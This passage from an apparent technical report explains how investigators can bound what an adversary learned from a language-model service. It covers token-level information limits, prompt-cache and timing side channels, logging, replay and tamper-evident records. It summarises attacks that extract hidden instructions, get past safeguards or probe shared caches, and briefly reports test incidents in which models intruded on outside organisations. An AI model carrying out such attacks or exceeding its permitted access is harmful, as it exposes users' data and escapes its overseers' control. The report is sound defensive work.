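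The comparison should use the smallest version of the secret that would still be useful. If the model works almost as well with half a byte per parameter, it takes up 500 gigabytes, and the same answers could hold up to 6.8 percent of it. Compression also shrinks documents, often to a small fraction of their size on disk.

The limit cannot rule out the leak of a small secret. A 256-bit key needs only 16 tokens at 17 bits each. Even written as 64 hexadecimal characters, it fits in one short answer, as would a password or the name of a takeover target.

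### Predictable answers carry less

Most tokens carry far less than 17 bits, because the text before them makes them easy to predict. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) describes how to turn this into a file size. A compressor asks a language model for the probability p of each token that actually comes next, and spends

−log2 p

bits on it. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 99 percent costs about 0.014.

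Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced while solving competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent were above 0.672, which is less than one bit whether the figure is in bits or nats. The unpredictable tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could continue in several ways. Word endings and pieces of code were nearly certain.

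*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a large model's answers to coding and mathematics problems to about 7 percent of their original size. If a token is about four characters long, this is a little over 2 bits per token. At this rate, the limit on what 16 million answers can carry falls from 34 gigabytes to about 5.

The compressed size can replace the simple count because fewer than 2^(B+1) different transcripts can compress to B bits or less. But the model used for compression must not have access to the secret. In the door code example, the assistant has 1987 in its context and gives that code with a probability of 90 percent, so the code compresses to 0.15 bits under the assistant's own predictions. A public model that has never seen the building manual would give all 10,000 codes equal probability, so the code would take 13.3 bits.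 Only the 13.3-bit figure limits what the adversary learned. An investigator who reran the log through the original deployment would wrongly conclude that the assistant had disclosed almost nothing, because the assistant could predict the code by copying it from its context.

A provider that can check each token against the model may also limit how much information a compromised server could leak by altering answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that each token can then leak at most the logarithm of the number of tokens that would pass the check.

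### Richer formats carry more

The 17-bit figure assumes that the adversary received only text, but some services have returned much more. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek let users see the 20 most likely tokens at each step and their log probabilities. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return the log probability of only the chosen token. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per answer, 32 bits for each log probability and 16 bits for each logit.

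| Returned at each step | Bits at most | 16,000 answers | 16 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen token | 17 | 34 MB | 34 GB |
| Chosen token and its log probability | 49 | 98 MB | 98 GB |
| Chosen token, plus the top 20 with log probabilities | 997 | 2 GB | 2 TB |
| All 131,072 logits | about 2.1 million | 4.2 TB | 4,200 TB |

With the top 20 tokens, 16 million answers could in principle hold the whole trillion-parameter model. This doesn't mean that they do, but the limit no longer rules it out. (Attacks that do recover some parameters from logits are a separate matter.)

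If a service returns several sampled answers to each query, the investigator has to count all of them. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, also count as output. An embedding of 1,536 numbers at 32 bits each can carry as many bits as 2,900 tokens of text, even if the query was a single word.

Real attacks also need fewer queries when the model returns more than its answers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested attempts to extract hidden instructions, get around safeguards and recover deleted training text on seven models. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Access to logits reduced this to about a hundred, and visible reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the adversary turned on logits or visible reasoning, as well as how many answers it received.

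### A limit that survives a bad log

An investigator can calculate the basic limit from the number of output tokens and the format of the answers, without their text. Billing records may include the number even for a customer with zero data retention. Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide, for instance, shows a response that includes its output token count alongside the counts for cached input.

Even without records of a model's answers, a provider can use a rate limit to bound how much information an adversary received. Suppose an adversary had an account for two weeks that could receive at most 80,000 output tokens per minute. Even if it never paused, it received at most 1.6 billion tokens, which carry no more than 3.4 gigabytes. This bound assumes that the rate limit worked and that the adversary had no other accounts.

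The bound doesn't show what information leaked. The same 34 megabytes could be the code for many websites or a customer database. The investigator can use the bound to rule out a complete copy of a large model, but not to decide whom to notify or which keys to replace.

The number of bits also doesn't measure the value of what an adversary learned. An adversary who already has a good model may want to know only which of two training methods worked, and that one bit could save months of experiments. Rinberg and colleagues tried to show how much a few bits can do. Claude Haiku, a small model, asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem Haiku had got wrong, then tried again. On easier tests, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and a larger model had solved.

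Most of this improvement didn't come from Opus, though. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved nearly as many problems on most of the tests as when Opus answered them, and it did better on a set of competition mathematics problems. The largest gain from having Opus answer was about 9 percentage points, in geometry. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can transfer much ability. The objection to the limit still stands, because distillation doesn't need the original parameters, and showing that the transcript was too small to hold them doesn't establish how good the copy is.

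### Response times and shared caches

An adversary also receives information that a log of the text leaves out. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what commercial services already return: the reason an answer stopped, token counts that include hidden reasoning, the number of input tokens read from a cache, an identifier for the system that ran the query, error messages, and the timing of the stream. Apart from timing, 200 bits of this data per answer would add only about 1 percent to the 17,000 bits of text. Timing can add more, because an adversary who can distinguish 100 different gaps between tokens receives up to 6.6 bits from each gap. That would raise the limit for 16 million answers from 34 gigabytes to about 47.

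These additions can be decisive when the secret is small, though they hardly matter for one as large as a model. Ellis and colleagues combined the log probability of the chosen token with the delay before the first token to estimate a model's internal dimensions. On 32 open models, the average error was 23 percent for the network's width. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, it was about 53 percent for depth and parameter count. The attack needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, over ten times as many as 16 million answers contain. A token count is therefore enough to rule out this attack in most breaches, but not a more efficient one.

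*Prompt caching* also leaks information about other people's queries. After processing a long prompt, a server keeps the intermediate results for a while. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses them and responds sooner. When customers share a cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins, send that text, and learn from a quick response that the guess was right.

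In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent long strings of random letters, and another then sent strings with the same first 95 percent. Response times revealed caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared a cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

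More recent measurements found better but incomplete separation between users. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. But sharing reappeared at all three when the queries went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests under its own credentials. All of these tests at Groq and 4.8 percent of those at OpenAI produced a cache hit, meaning that the server reused another user's prompt. The evidence at those two providers was a response field that reports the number of cached tokens, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to time the responses. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials.

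Providers now document these boundaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that organizations don't share caches, and Anthropic says that on most platforms it also separates workspaces within an organization. Microsoft's *prompt caching* page rules out sharing between Azure subscriptions. But an adversary with stolen credentials is already inside the boundary. The Mythos group, which used a contractor's credentials, may have been able to test whether the contractor's staff had just sent a particular prompt. OpenAI warns of such probing between users of a single application and offers separate cache keys to prevent it.

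Probing the cache is difficult. According to Anthropic's guide, a cached prompt on Claude Mythos Preview must have at least 2,048 tokens, and the match must be exact up to a marked point, so an adversary would need to know nearly all of a long prompt in advance. The entry also expires after five minutes by default unless someone uses it again. An adversary could realistically probe for a standard contract in which only the client's name is unknown, by sending one version for each likely client.

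*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of the timing signal also depends on model size, prompt length, system load and hardware, with larger models more exposed. An investigator can't recover those conditions from the text of the answers. Giving each user a separate cache removes the signal, but *Mirage* (2026) notes that the provider then loses the savings from prompts that many users share.

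Other timing attacks require access to network traffic rather than an account. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that methods for speeding up models make predictable text arrive faster. They used this pattern in encrypted traffic to infer the language of a conversation with ChatGPT or Claude. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used packet sizes and timings to recognize questions about money laundering. They projected that for 17 of 28 commercial models, an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20 percent of such conversations without false alarms, even if only 1 in 10,000 conversations was on that topic. An eavesdropper sends no queries, so the provider's log would not show the attack.

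Cache probing leaves a trace because each guess is a query, and a series of long prompts that differ only in a name is easy to spot. If the provider kept the cached-token counts, the investigator can also look for prompts that produced a hit the first time the adversary sent them. The adversary learned from each such hit that someone else had sent the same text shortly before.

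## Logging that makes a later investigation possible

An investigator can use cached-token counts, or any other trace of a breach, only if somebody arranged to keep them before the breach happened. Making such arrangements is called *forensic readiness*. Tan's *Forensic Readiness* (2001) gave it two aims, to make the evidence as useful as possible and the investigation as cheap as possible. Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) set out a procedure that begins with deciding what kinds of incident would call for evidence.

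Tan judged a contest in which 13 participants analyzed disk images from a computer that intruders had broken into. Participants took an average of 40 hours to work out what the intruders had done in about two hours. Tan thought one good lead, such as the time of an alarm, could halve a long investigation. The paper recommends sending logs to a separate machine, where an intruder can't easily alter them, and synchronizing all clocks so that investigators can put events in order.

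The US standards agency NIST published guides to log management and to forensics in 2006, and a draft revision of the log management guide in 2023. The 2006 guides long predate today's language models and don't cover details such as contexts or sampling settings.

### What an email log revealed about a breach

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to China read the email of 22 organizations and 503 individuals, all of them Microsoft customers. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

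The State Department discovered the intrusion using MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access that Microsoft then sold only with a premium license. The department's security team had written its own rule to raise an alert when the log showed unusual access. The Commerce Department didn't have that license. Microsoft turned the log on for Commerce after the breach, but couldn't supply earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told Commerce that the group had accessed its data on 21 June, but other logs later showed access dating back to 6 June. The British victims didn't have the log either, and nobody knows how many of their emails the group took.

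MailItemsAccessed records two kinds of access. When someone opens a single message (a *bind*), the log includes the message's identifier, so investigators can list the messages the intruder obtained and read them for sensitive information. When a desktop version of Outlook downloads a folder (a *sync*), the log identifies only the folder, because listing every message would produce too many records. Microsoft tells investigators to assume that the intruder took everything in that folder, or the whole mailbox if the sync used the same IP address and mail protocol as the intruder's other activity.

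A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* describes another gap. If a mailbox generated more than 1,000 of these records in less than 24 hours, the system stopped recording binds for the next 24 hours. Fewer than 1 percent of mailboxes reached this limit, but an intruder copying a large amount of mail was more likely than most users to reach it. Investigators who found that a mailbox had reached the limit had to assume that the intruder took all the mail. Microsoft's current guidance no longer mentions this limit.

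Suppose a mailbox holds 8,000 messages, 300 of them in a folder about a trip. If the log shows only 14 binds by the intruder, the intruder read at most 14 messages. If it shows a sync of the trip folder, that upper bound rises to 300 or more, and if a day of records is missing, it rises to 8,000. The intruder may have read the same 14 messages in all three cases.

The bound of 14 also holds only if nobody could take mail without leaving a record. The US cybersecurity agency CISA tested this by imitating the group's method as far as it could without the stolen key. It concluded that the group couldn't have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed records. A model provider could similarly test its own logs by running known attacks and checking that each one leaves a trace.

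Microsoft extended the log to standard licenses in 2024. Organizations also have to analyze it, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few analyzed its many records in detail.

### What to record about each answer

The table lists what a provider would need to record about each query to a language model.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Account, access key, session and network address | Who sent the query, and what else did they send? |
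| Exact version of the model and its filters | Which system should an investigator rerun? |
| Full context | What private text could the model have copied? |
| Identifiers and hashes of retrieved documents | Which documents, in which version, reached the model? |
| Sampling settings and random seed | How likely was this answer, and can anyone reproduce it? |
| Complete output, with any logits or probabilities sent | What did the adversary receive? |
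| Tool calls and their results | What did the model look up or change in other systems? |
| Refusals and blocked drafts | What was the adversary looking for, and what did the refusals reveal? |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes records for 14 kinds of threat, including leaks of private data and theft of the model. For document searches, the records would include each document's identifier, rank and source, and a hash of the passage retrieved. A *hash* is a short code computed from a text that changes if the text does. Without it, an investigator might look up a contract by its identifier and not realize that someone had revised it after the breach.

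A log entry that records only that an assistant searched the contracts folder has the same weakness as a sync record. Investigators must assume that every contract in the folder reached the model. If the log also records the identifiers of the documents that reached the model, investigators can start from an exact list and trace which of those documents got into the answers.

Storing the full context can take a lot of space because an agent resends much of the same text at every step. Suppose an agent calls the model 50 times while its context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The 50 contexts contain about 2.5 million tokens, or 10 megabytes at four bytes per token. If the provider stores each piece of text once and refers to it by its hash, it needs only about 400 kilobytes plus the references. It also needs to store only the logits it sent out, not every logit the model computed. A 500-token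 answer with the 20 most likely tokens and their log probabilities at each step takes about 62 kilobytes.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents with separate fields for what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action and what the action changed. In the paper's tests, searches of these fields for safety-rule decisions and delegated tasks returned only relevant entries. With an ordinary text search, 1.3 percent of the results were relevant for safety-rule decisions and 7.7 percent for delegated tasks.

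Their design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid logging it. A log for investigating disclosure should include any reasoning that the user could see, since an adversary could have learned from it as easily as from the answer.

### Why a rerun may not give the same answer

*Replay* means running logged queries again, or running a known attack on the logged answers, to measure what an adversary could have recovered. Rerunning a query exactly requires more than its text. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of AI agents, would save the random seed, the sampling settings, a hash identifying the model version and every tool response. During a replay, software would give the model the saved responses instead of calling the tools again. Otherwise the model might retrieve a newer document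 or send the same email twice.

Even with detailed logs, rerunning a query can produce a different answer. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Servers usually process several users' queries together, and the number of queries in the group can change the order of additions inside the model. This can change the logits slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may then pick a different one, which can change the rest of the answer. If each token had a 99.9 percent chance of matching, a 500-token answer would match completely only about 61 percent of the time.

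This matters little if the provider kept the original answer. The investigator can run the model on the logged context and answer and compute the probability of each token without sampling. Small rounding differences hardly affect the result.

An investigator can search the model's original answers for a secret, but if those answers are lost, can only sample new ones and estimate the chance that the adversary received it. Suppose an adversary asked an assistant for a door code once, and the code appears in 30 of 200 replays of the query. The chance that the adversary received the code is about 15 percent, with a margin of error from about 11 to 21 percent. If the adversary asked ten times, the chance of receiving it at least once rises to about 80 percent. Even if the code never appears in 200 replays, the chance per query could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

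These figures assume that the model and its settings haven't changed. Customers who use a model over the internet often can't check this, because the provider may update it without telling them. Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no claim about causes in such cases, because the margin of error would be meaningless. They consider the largest gap in their proposal to be determining when a replay is valid. Providers can help by keeping retired models for at least as long as they keep the logs of those models' answers.

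### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder may alter the log to hide what happened, and an employee may do so to avoid blame. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone alters entry 500, it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501. Someone who controls the whole log could still hide the change by rewriting every later entry, so the provider has to regularly publish the latest hash or give it to an outsider.

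A *Merkle tree* lets someone check one entry without seeing the rest. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a set of a million takes 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes.

The Agent Flight Recorder uses both methods. It builds a tree for each batch of entries and links each batch to the one before:

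R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

H is the hash function, M_t is the root of the tree for batch t, R_t is the value that the recorder publishes on a blockchain, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If someone removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the log. In tests on simulated agent activity, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different people different histories. The system typically added 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

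These methods protect only what reached the log. If an intruder takes over the machine that writes the entries, later entries may be false, and an event that was never recorded leaves nothing to check. A single missing session can invalidate an upper bound. Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering the entries separately for each channel, such as model calls or tool calls, so that a missing number reveals a missing entry. They would place the recorders outside the agents' control, at points that agents have to pass through to act.

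A channel without a recorder would still leave no gap in the numbers. The operator would therefore publish a signed list, before the system starts work, of the channels it records and the known ones it doesn't. Investigators could then tell whether evidence is missing because someone removed it or because nobody planned to collect it. HANSARD is a design, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether anyone could afford to run it on a busy service.

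### Evidence on the adversary's computers

When a provider's log is missing, the adversary may have kept a copy. In the Storm-0558 case, investigators obtained a disk image from a US company that had rented a server to the hackers, and the State Department used it to identify one more compromised account. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware groups. The servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 ransomware builds.

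When adversaries run a model on their own computers, for example to go through stolen documents, no provider has a log of their queries. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, installed and used three popular programs for running models locally (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) on clean Windows and Linux systems, then examined the disks and memory for traces. These included plain-text prompt histories and detailed records of which models had run. Ollama and LM Studio keep such files in predictable folders, but llama.cpp has no standard location, so investigators may have to search the whole disk.

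Murtuza assumed that the user had not encrypted the disk, shredded files or worked from a removable operating system. A careful adversary may do all three. Files found on a seized computer can therefore raise the demonstrated minimum of what the adversary learned, but finding none doesn't lower the upper bound.

### Linking accounts to one adversary

An upper bound on what the adversary learned, such as one from a query audit or a privacy budget, has to cover all of the adversary's accounts together. If 40 customer records entered the context through one account and 35 different ones through another, the bound is 75 records. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belonged to the same adversary.

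In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft could identify the hackers' activity by the key they had stolen. Microsoft's own systems had stopped signing tokens with that key, so any token with its signature came from the hackers. Microsoft could search its logs for the signature and identify victims across 22 organizations, most of which could not have found out for themselves.

A model provider will rarely have such a clear marker. An adversary using access keys stolen from five unrelated customers looks like five customers. The provider has to compare weaker evidence, such as payment details, network addresses, working hours and the wording of prompts. Network addresses can mislead. Storm-0558, for example, sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in with ordinary traffic. Similar prompts can come from unrelated people who copied the same template.

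For a demonstrated minimum, the investigator should count only accounts that clearly belonged to the adversary, but an upper bound has to include every account that nobody can rule out. Suppose three accounts certainly belonged to the adversary and retrieved 40 records, 12 of which appear in the answers. Another five accounts may have belonged to it and retrieved 60 other records. The minimum is 12, and the upper bound is all 100 retrieved records. Networks set up to copy a model can be far larger than these eight accounts.

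An investigator may also have to separate several people who shared one account, as in the Mythos case. Microsoft's email log records a session identifier and network address for each access, which helps investigators tell an intruder from the mailbox's owner. This is harder when a company resells access to other providers' models under its own credentials, because the provider's log may show only the reseller's account. Unless the reseller passes on an identifier for each user, investigators will also need the reseller's logs.

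### Searching the transcripts

A provider with millions of transcripts also needs a way to search them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is good evidence that such a search is possible. The company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July 2026 and had found the three incidents described earlier by the next day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the review would have missed them if Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

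The review covered what the models had done, which may be easier to find than what an outsider learned. A model that reaches the internet leaves recognizable traces, but a model's paraphrase of a trade secret may share no distinctive words with the original. Even in the easier case, the first review missed a fourth incident. The transcripts also came from Anthropic's own tests, so keeping them raised fewer privacy problems than keeping customers' conversations would.

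### How long to keep the records

Logs that help investigators are also attractive to thieves. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a company that sells access to other companies' models, had left 17.6 million files open to anyone on the internet, including more than 144,000 chat logs. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the logs contained prompts, answers, times and the name of the model used, and some gave home addresses and dates of birth. Those are many of the fields an investigator would want. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, adds that the files also included business documents.

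The researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything. But as outsiders, they presumably couldn't see the storage system's access records, so this is weak evidence that nobody did. A store of transcripts needs its own access log, as a mailbox does.

Such exposures are not rare. The app Chat & Ask AI exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users (404 Media, *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*). In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, disclosed its second security incident, which exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking service (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*).

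As a test, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November. Each contained unique web addresses and login credentials that existed only to raise an alarm if anyone used them. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties visited the addresses and tried the credentials. Dragos found evidence that intruders had compromised some providers and that some companies selling computing through online marketplaces had read customers' prompts without permission.

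A customer can avoid part of this risk with a zero-retention contract, but the customer's own records then become the main evidence of a breach. If the customer's software assembles the context, it can log which documents it sent to the model and what the model returned. These logs don't help if an adversary steals the customer's access key and queries the model directly, because those queries never pass through the customer's software. Before signing, a customer should therefore ask whether the provider will still keep the time, network address and token count of each query.

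A provider that keeps content should keep it for longer than a breach is likely to go unnoticed. Bloomberg reported the access to Mythos two weeks after it began. If the vendor's logs lasted only seven days, the group's first week of queries would already have been gone. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that, because the standard logs went back only 30 days, the intrusion may have begun before the published start date. Once a provider suspects a breach, it should suspend deletion for every account that might be involved.

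Under the EU's AI Act, organizations that use high-risk AI systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment and some uses in education and migration, but an ordinary chatbot usually doesn't qualify. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, point out that a company that builds a recruitment system on someone else's model must meet the Act's requirements, including record-keeping, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's provider. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Investigators therefore can't assume that six months of logs exist.

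Courts can also order a company to keep records. In May 2025, the US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't apply to business customers with zero data retention, and the requirement to keep new logs ended that September. Such an order can't recover logs a company has already deleted.

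Sardianos and colleagues suggest deleting the content after a fixed period but keeping the hashes, which they call commitments, for years. They consider six months short compared with how long intruders go unnoticed and lawsuits last. Hashes take up little space and contain no readable text. If a copy of a transcript turns up on an adversary's server, the provider can hash it to check whether it matches the original. If no copy survives, the hashes show only that an exchange took place.

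Someone can still recover a short answer from its hash. If the answer was "The door code is 1987", anyone with the hash could try all 10,000 possible codes in less than a second. Adding a long random value to each answer before hashing it prevents this, but an investigator then needs that value to check a surviving copy against its hash. The provider could give the value to the customer, or store it separately under stricter access rules.

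Encryption can reduce the risk while the content still exists. The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand gets only those three keys. But the software derives all the keys in a batch from one master key. A court could still demand that key, and anyone who holds it can read the whole batch.

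## Which private documents and instructions reached the adversary

Even with a complete log, an investigator has to work out which queries drew on a particular document or record. Database researchers studied this problem for systems that return individual records. *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of Alice, who has a blood test at the company Healthco and then starts receiving advertisements for a diabetes test. She suspects that Healthco passed on her result, and US health privacy law lets her demand the name of everyone who received it.

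### Finding every query that used a record

In the system that Agrawal and colleagues built, the investigator describes the leaked data in an *audit expression*, which looks much like an ordinary database query. The system then returns every past query that used those data. Suppose a hospital has three patients:

| Patient | ZIP code | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95120 | Diabetes |
| Ben | 94110 | Cancer |
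| Carla | 95120 | Asthma |

The investigator wants to know whether anyone learned which disease a patient in ZIP code 95120 has. The log contains two queries. The query for the names of all patients with diabetes returned Ana, and the query for those with cancer returned Ben.

Database researchers call a record a tuple, and an *indispensable tuple* is one whose removal would change a query's result. The system flags a query if it used every column named in the audit expression and at least one tuple is indispensable to both the query and the expression. It flags the first query because of Ana's record. The result contained only her name, but the query selected her by disease, so the person who ran it learned that she has diabetes. The system clears the second query because only Ben's record is indispensable to it, and he lives in another ZIP code.

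Agrawal and colleagues make an exception for averages and treat every record that went into one as indispensable, because removing a record can leave an average unchanged even though the query used it. This would happen if Ana's treatment lasted exactly as long as the average treatment.

The system stores the text of each query, along with its time, user and purpose, and keeps the old version of any record that someone changes. It can then test each query against the data as they were when the query ran. It does not store the results, which would take up more space and would not show whose records went into an average.

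The second query shows a weakness in this test. Anyone who sees that Ben is the only patient with cancer also learns that Ana and Carla don't have it, but the system clears the query. Agrawal and colleagues also limited the test to queries in isolation and assumed that nobody combined the results with outside knowledge.

### Stricter tests

Suppose the audit expression covers names and diseases together. One query lists patient numbers with names, and another lists patient numbers with diseases. Neither query uses both columns, so both pass the original test, but together they reveal each patient's disease. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) extended the test to batches of queries and gave an efficient algorithm for semantic auditing, their term for checking a batch against the actual records.

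They also considered syntactic auditing, which flags a batch if it would be suspicious for at least one possible set of records. It would flag the cancer query, since a patient in 95120 could have had cancer. It also doesn't require the old records, which may be gone by the time of the investigation, but it is NP-hard. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, found a looser version, weak syntactic suspiciousness, that an auditor can check efficiently for a large class of queries. A patent application, *Auditing Queries Using Query Differentials*, adds that nobody knew whether any commercial database could trace access to a single record.

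Gerome Miklau and Dan Suciu proposed a much stricter standard in 2004, called perfect secrecy. It requires released answers to leave the probability of every possible secret unchanged. They proved that, if records are independent of one another, a query meets this standard only when no possible record could affect both the answer and the secret. The cancer query rightly fails, but so does a query for the hospital's total number of patients, because a total of zero would have meant that Ana had no disease on file. Almost any useful answer fails for the same reason.

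Alexandre Evfimievski, Ronald Fagin and David Woodruff (2008) relaxed this standard for audits of past queries. Under their definition, *epistemic privacy*, an answer is a breach only if it could make someone more confident of the secret. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Bob has HIV and, if he does, a 50 percent chance that he has had a blood transfusion. The database then confirms that "if Bob has HIV, he has had a transfusion". This rules out the 5 percent chance that he has HIV without a transfusion, so the probability of HIV falls from 10 percent to 5/95, or about 5.3 percent. The confirmation can never raise the probability of HIV, whatever the starting probabilities, so it is not a breach.

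If the statement had been false, however, the answer would have revealed that Bob has HIV. A simulatable auditor would refuse the query because it has to consider every possible answer beforehand. An investigator knows which answer the database gave and can conclude that it did not reveal that Bob has HIV.

The strict standards are most useful to a defender for ruling out queries. If a query passes the perfect secrecy test for a secret, the investigator can leave it out of the upper bound for that secret. Nearly every query fails the test, so the investigator learns very little from a failure.

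### Twenty passages and an answer that uses three

When an assistant searches a collection of documents before answering, the search is a database query, so an investigator can trace which documents it returned if the log identifies them. It is harder to determine which of those documents the model used.

The test for an indispensable tuple doesn't carry over well to passages in a model's context, because removing any passage usually changes the probability of the answer at least slightly, so nearly every passage would count as indispensable. An investigator should therefore treat everything in the context as possibly disclosed, and use the wording of the answer to establish the minimum that was disclosed.

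Suppose an adversary asks a company's assistant about penalties for late deliveries. The search step places 20 passages from eight supplier contracts in the context. The answer quotes a clause from one contract, gives a penalty of 0.8 percent per week from another, and paraphrases a third supplier's right to cancel. If the log is complete and nothing else in the context came from the contracts, the upper bound is the text of the 20 passages rather than all eight contracts. The demonstrated minimum is only the quoted clause, the penalty and the right to cancel, because the adversary didn't receive the full text of the three passages they came from.

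An investigator has to check that the figure and the paraphrase came from the contracts, because a model can produce common terms without access to them, and many contracts let a customer cancel after long delays. Running the same query without the relevant passage helps test this. If the model still gives 0.8 percent in most runs, the figure may have come from somewhere else. If it almost never does, the passage is the likely source.

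Removing each passage in turn can also reveal less obvious influence. The investigator computes the probability of the logged answer with all 20 passages and then with each one missing, which takes 21 runs of the model. Suppose the answer becomes 12 times less likely without a fourth passage, although no sentence in the answer seems to come from it. That passage may have led the model to call the penalty "unusually high". The investigator would then have reason to raise the estimate of what the adversary learned, but probably not the minimum.

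This method can also miss a source. If two contracts contain the 0.8 percent penalty, removing either one hardly changes the answer, because the model can still read the figure in the other. The investigator would have to remove them together.

The upper bound of 20 passages counts only text, so it leaves out what an answer implies about other documents. An answer such as "none of the suppliers has a penalty above 1 percent" reveals something about every contract the search covered, including those it didn't return. The cancer query raised the same problem. The investigator should read such statements separately, as claims about the whole collection.

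Some private text also reaches the context without a search. Zhang and colleagues list shared memory and reuse of an old context among the ways one user's material can enter another user's session. They also list searches that return documents the user has no right to see. An investigator who traces only the documents an adversary was allowed to open would miss text that arrived in any of these ways.

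NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) covers a different kind of breach, in which an intruder took over one of the company's servers, but it also separates confirmed from possible exposure. NEAR AI confirmed that the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data, including chat histories, from 18 agents. It added that on 8 November the intruder could also have observed the requests the server was processing, including some in confidential mode. An upper bound on what the intruder learned should include those requests as well as the confirmed downloads, which are only the minimum.

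### Labels that follow the data

A provider can narrow the upper bound by limiting what enters the context. In *information-flow control*, every piece of data carries a label specifying, for instance, who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces of data inherits all their restrictions. If an assistant reads a salary file that only managers may see, its next answer carries that restriction, and the system can refuse to send it to anyone else.

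Once all 20 passages are in the context, the answer carries all of their labels, including those of the 17 passages it didn't use, so the labels alone don't show which passages it used. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, deals with this problem by hiding data from the main model. The system can store a search result in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a separate, isolated model a question about it. The system can restrict the isolated model's reply to a fixed format, such as yes or no.

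In the contract example, an isolated model could check each passage and return only a yes or no on whether it contains a penalty for late delivery. If the answer is yes for five passages and the main model opens only those, the upper bound falls from 20 passages to five, plus one bit about each of the other 15. Those bits add up if the adversary asks many questions about the same passages, but at 17 bits per token, a single sentence of free text could carry far more.

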